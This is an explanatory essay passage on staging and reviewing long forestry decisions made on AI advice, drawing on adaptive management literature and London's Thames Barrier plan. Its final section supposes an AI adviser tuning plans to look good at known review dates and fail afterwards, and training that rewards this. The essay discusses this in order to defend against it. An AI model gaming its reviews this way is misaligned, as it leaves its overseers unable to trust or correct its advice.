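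The simulations behind this rule also tied the sardines' productivity to the environment, so more runs could not have revealed whether the pier was a good place to measure the environment. At a workshop in 2013, scientists concluded from other measurements that temperatures at the pier no longer followed those in most of the waters offshore, and that data from research cruises predicted young sardines better. Punt and colleagues report that managers then needed new simulations and a new rule.

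Evaluators can reduce the danger by having different people build the valleys from different data before they see the recommendation. Evaluators can also ask the adviser, a rival system and a few foresters which assumptions the plan depends on, and then build valleys in which each assumption is false.

This shows how much depends on an assumption even when nobody can check it. Suppose that, in a given valley, a mixture of oak and pine stores 30 tonnes more carbon per hectare than spruce if oak tolerates the heat there, and 20 tonnes less if it doesn't. The mixture then stores more carbon on average if the chance that oak tolerates the heat is above 20 / (30 + 20), or 40%. The simulation can't estimate that chance, but foresters can look for evidence in places that already have such summers. The method fails when an assumption is so familiar that nobody thinks to list it, such as the belief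 that a pest will stay on the other side of the mountains.

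## How can a long decision be staged so that bad advice shows early?

The agency could commit only part of the 500-hectare slope in 2026, planting it as the adviser recommends, and decide about the rest after seeing how the trees do. This approach is called adaptive management: managers make a decision in steps, monitor the results and revise the plan by rules agreed beforehand. Working in steps also limits how much land bad advice can spoil before anybody notices.

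### What to agree before planting

Many managers believe they practise adaptive management because they monitor their work and sometimes change it. Williams, Szaro and Shapiro (2009), in *Adaptive Management*, a guide for the US Department of the Interior, ask for more. Managers should first predict what each option will do, so that later observations can show which assumptions were wrong. On the slope, the agreement might look like this:

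| What to agree | Invented example for species A |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 80% of seedlings alive in year 5, and leaves shading 40% of the ground in year 10 |
| Monitoring | Foresters who don't work with the adviser measure 50 randomly chosen plots |
| Review dates | Autumn 2031 and autumn 2036 |
| Response | If less than 25% of the ground is shaded in 2036, the remaining land gets a safer species |

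Without an agreed response, the foresters who chose species A could look at a poor result in 2036 and decide to give the species another five years.

A missed prediction isn't always the adviser's fault. Williams and colleagues point out that results can differ from predictions because people carried out the plan badly, conditions changed or the monitoring was inadequate. If the contractor left the seedlings in the sun for a week before planting them, we can learn little about the species from their death.

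The method works best when results arrive before the next decision. Wildlife managers can see how ducks responded to one year's hunting rules before they set the next year's. Williams and colleagues warn that in forestry the relevant results may take decades to appear. They note that managers can also apply what they learn at some sites to similar sites later, which would suit an agency that replants a different burnt slope each year.

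### What waiting is worth

Suppose planting species A everywhere gains 100 if it suits the slope and loses 60 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Planting it at once is worth 20 on average, while a safe species gains 15 either way, so an agency that had to decide everything in 2026 would choose A.

Instead, the agency could plant A on a fifth of the land and decide about the rest in year 10, when it will be clear whether A suits the slope. Say the delay costs a tenth of whatever the later planting is worth. The parts add up like this:

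- A on the first fifth: 0.2 × 20 = 4
- The rest, if A suits the slope: 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72
- The rest, if it doesn't and the agency plants the safe species: 0.8 × 0.9 × 15 = 10.8

The last two are equally likely, so staging is worth 4 + (72 + 10.8)/2 = 45.4, more than twice as much as planting A everywhere at once.

If the agency learns nothing by year 10, it will plant A on the rest anyway, and staging is worth 4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 18.4. That is less than 20 because the delay reduces the value of the later planting.

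Real reviews fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that the review catches an unsuitable species and *f* the chance that it wrongly rejects a suitable one. If the agency follows the review's verdict,

value of staging = 18.4 + 27*c* − 30.6*f*.

With no false alarms, staging is the better choice if the review catches at least 6% of unsuitable species. But a review that catches half of the unsuitable species and also rejects 40% of the suitable ones makes staging worth 19.7, slightly less than planting at once. The agency should therefore consider both kinds of error when it sets the 25% threshold in its agreement. Finding a valid early sign here means determining how well shade in year 10 predicts a closed forest in year 40.

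The formula also shows what the agency loses if a fault can't appear by year 10. For example, *c* is zero for a pest that attacks after 20 years.

A smaller trial would be even better if it gives an equally clear answer. With A on 5% of the land instead of 20%, staging is worth about 50. The agency could easily learn more from 25 hectares spread over the dry, wet, steep and flat parts of the slope than from 100 hectares of its best soil.

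### Trying something in order to learn

In passive adaptive management, managers do whatever currently looks best and learn from the results. In active adaptive management, they choose some actions partly in order to learn. *Passive and active adaptive management* (Williams, 2011) compares approaches of both kinds by their objectives, costs and potential learning rates, using the example of when to lower the water in ponds on a wildlife refuge.

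On the slope, the choice between them could decide whether the agency learns anything about species A. Suppose the evaluator distrusts the adviser and gives A only a 40% chance of suiting the slope. Planting A everywhere is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4, while the safe species is still worth 15. A passive manager therefore plants the safe species everywhere and keeps collecting data about it but none about A. A manager can stay in the forecast trap in the same way.

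An active manager plants A on a fifth of the land anyway. With a clear answer in year 10, this is worth

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 15) = 36.1.

Advice that is probably wrong can still be worth testing if the test is small and the possible gain is large. The agency should randomly assign species A and the safe species to several plots each. Otherwise, it may credit a species with results that came from good soil.

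Small trials can also miss effects that appear only on a large scale. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) gives an example from the Fraser River in Canada. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, and Ray Hilborn wanted to reduce fishing for sockeye salmon across the river system to test whether the stocks would recover to much higher levels. Government biologists proposed a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that this would not show whether salmon would return to spawning sites they had abandoned, since that might happen only once numbers had risen throughout the system. Pink salmon had already recolonised part of the river. A few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper tributaries.

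The slope could have the opposite problem. A beetle that builds up only in large, unbroken stands of species A might spare a 25-hectare trial and then destroy a 500-hectare planting.

### Trigger points on the Thames

London has used a staged plan for its flood defences since 2012. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs the Thames Barrier, closes the Barrier's steel gates across the river when it expects a tide to overtop the walls upstream. According to the Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), staff check ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, Barrier closures, the number of people at risk and the area of habitat. They revise the whole plan every ten years.

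A trigger point is a value of an indicator at which managers have agreed to act. For the Thames Barrier, the limit is an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The agreed response is to raise the walls upstream, so that the gates can stay open for higher tides. The plan fixes how high the walls must be at each stage, and reviews change only the dates. The plan also depends on a prediction that, by 2040, forecasts of high tides will always be accurate to within 0.2 metres. If they aren't, the Environment Agency may have to close the gates more often as a precaution and raise the walls sooner.

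The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full revision changed:

| | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

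The upstream deadline moved because of a model, and the actual number of closures caused none of these changes. That number has ranged from a handful in most years to 50 in 2013–14, and as of 2021 the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that simulates many futures, with different sea levels, storm surges, tidal cycles and river flows, and counts the closures in each. Planners who set a trigger point still have to trust a long-range model like this, because if they waited until closures averaged 50 a year, they would have no time left to raise the walls.

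The latest date for a decision is the date the result is needed minus the time it takes to build. A new barrier could take 30 years, so one that must work by 2070 requires a decision by 2040. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. That would move the latest decision date to between 2020 and 2030.

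Citing the same report, Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that closures are expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average, the Barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls meant to relieve it. Some people inside the Environment Agency reportedly doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because it involves so many landowners. The agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, so it cannot carry out the agreed response alone.

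Keeping options open also has a cost. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, including two possible sites for a new barrier and areas of marsh that could store floodwater. Until the Environment Agency chooses one, it needs rights to the land for all of them. Waiting is still reasonable, because four of the options have very similar costs and benefits, and better data could easily change which is best.

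The reviews have at least continued. In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to the plan's home page, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). This is good evidence that an institution can keep reviewing a plan and change its dates. There is no evidence yet on whether it can meet those dates, since the first deadline for raising walls is 2040.

### Why most programmes stopped

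Few programmes have lasted as long as London's. By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises for adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Seven led to fairly large experiments, but only two had a good statistical design. In two other exercises, the planners could not find a practical experiment. The rest disappeared without a visible result or got stuck in endless modelling.

Walters blames the modelling partly on a belief that enough detail would make experiments unnecessary. An official at one workshop called its models "toy models" that should eventually give way to "real models". Walters replies that more detail adds numbers that nobody has measured well, and that errors multiply. In an invented example, a model multiplies five survival rates to get the number of young fish. If one rate is half what it should be, the answer will be too, however accurate the other four are.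 Other programmes stopped because people considered experiments too expensive or too risky for rare species, because officials and researchers protected their existing work, or because conservationists disagreed about which species mattered more.

Ten years later, Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most never carried out an experimental programme, and the few that did had serious monitoring problems. Walters traced most failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the hard work of leading a programme.

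Walters's standard is strict because it treats adaptive management as deliberate experimentation. A plan like London's, which is monitored and revised but doesn't include experiments, would count as a failure. A looser standard gives a similar result, however. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) found 1,336 articles in a search of the research literature, but only 61, covering 54 projects, explicitly claimed to put the method into practice. It also found that a small but growing number of projects had applied the method effectively to complex problems.

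Even a legal duty to manage adaptively may not be enough to ensure monitoring. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters cites California's marine reserves. The law required an adaptive approach and many people helped choose the sites, but few showed much interest in the monitoring that would show which reserves worked.

An abandoned review is as useless to the forestry agency as one that reveals nothing. If the year-10 review has only a 2 in 25 chance of being done properly, and always gives the right answer when it is, staging is worth 18.4 + 27 × 0.08, or 20.6, barely more than planting everything at once. With a 90% chance, it is worth 42.7. Walters's exercises concerned whole rivers and coasts, so 2 in 25 is probably too pessimistic for counting trees on one slope. Still, the agency would do well to set aside money in 2026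 for the 2036 review.

### What to keep on file

By 2036 the agency will probably have replaced its adviser several times, and the foresters who consulted it may have left. Whoever carries out the review will depend on what somebody wrote down:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings, and all the instructions, documents and search results it received | Finding out which system gave the advice and what it knew |
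| The full recommendation and the stated reasons | Checking the advice itself instead of somebody's summary |
| The rejected options, with a forecast for each | Judging how well the adviser compared the options |
| Dated predictions with probabilities, and how to measure each result | Scoring the adviser |
| What the agency actually did | Separating bad advice from bad execution |

The agency should ask for forecasts of the rejected options at the start, because a newer model in 2036 might already have data on how the trees did. It should also ask several times and keep all the answers.

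Someone other than the developer, such as a national archive or a university library, should hold the file, because the developer has an interest in how its advice looks and may not exist in 2066. The agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single word would produce a different code, so anybody could later check that the file has not been altered.

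These records would be enough to score the adviser, but not to ask it new questions, such as whether it would still have recommended species A if it had been told about a certain beetle. Asking new questions requires the model's weights. Even if the developer keeps them, as Anthropic has promised to do, an outside archive has no copy. If the agency used an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, it could store them itself, though it might have to accept a weaker adviser.

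Some existing rules and archives cover parts of this. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. A forestry adviser probably would not count as high-risk, and ten years would barely reach the 2036 review. ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US National Library of Medicine, is a closer model. Medical researchers register what they will measure and when, and the public can see earlier versions of each entry. Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station, keeps an archive of crop and soil samples from field experiments going back to 1843. The bird forecasts to 2050 that Harris and colleagues archived are the right kind of prediction because they are tied to specific dates, although they come from statistical models. An archive for AI advice would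 need rules like the registry's and would have to last as Rothamsted's has.

### Decisions that cannot be staged

Some projects, such as a flood barrier, can't be staged because they don't work when only partly built. Other actions can't be tried on a small scale because they spread, such as releasing a foreign insect to control a pest. Sometimes there isn't time for stages. In the replanting example, with a perfect review in year 10, staging is the better choice until the delay reduces the later value by about 65%. The loss could easily be larger than that if the bare soil above the town would wash away within two winters.

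Planners may still be able to stage the preparations. London can't build a barrier in stages, but it can secure land at several sites and raise walls to gain time. The forestry agency could sow grass to hold the soil while a trial runs, or have the nursery grow seedlings of both species so that the agency can switch quickly.

Adaptive management also requires that managers can influence the result. Where they have little control, Williams and colleagues suggest hedging or scenario planning (preparing for several possible futures). If a decision can be neither tested first nor corrected later, the evaluator has only the evidence available beforehand. It then makes sense to demand more evidence and to give more weight to how bad the result would be if the advice were wrong.

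### Errors that come after the last review

An adviser that knew the review dates could recommend a plan that does well until 2036 and fails in 2050. An AI system would need an unusual motive to do this on purpose, since its developer will have retired it long before either date. But the same result can happen unintentionally. If developers train later advisers on how plans did in their year-10 reviews, training will favour whatever looks good in year 10, as with the watered seedlings, regardless of what happens afterwards.

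Keeping the review dates secret or choosing them at random helps against an adviser that makes the trees look good for one particular autumn, but not when the trees are in fact healthy until year 35. Spreading the planting over time also helps less than it seems to. If the agency plants an equal area every year for 40 years, a fault that appears when trees are 10 years old will show after a quarter of the planting, but one that appears at 35 years will show only after 88% of it.

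Older trees of the same species elsewhere may show some of these late faults in advance. The agency can also schedule cheap inspections for the whole 40 years instead of stopping when planting ends, so it can at least thin or replant earlier.

It can limit the damage from faults that nobody foresees by limiting how much land depends on one recommendation. With the payoffs above, planting half the slope with A and half with the safe species pays 57.5 if A suits the slope and −22.5 if it doesn't. Compared with planting only A, this lowers the average from 20 to 17.5 but cuts the worst loss from 60 to 22.5, even if reviewers never find the fault.
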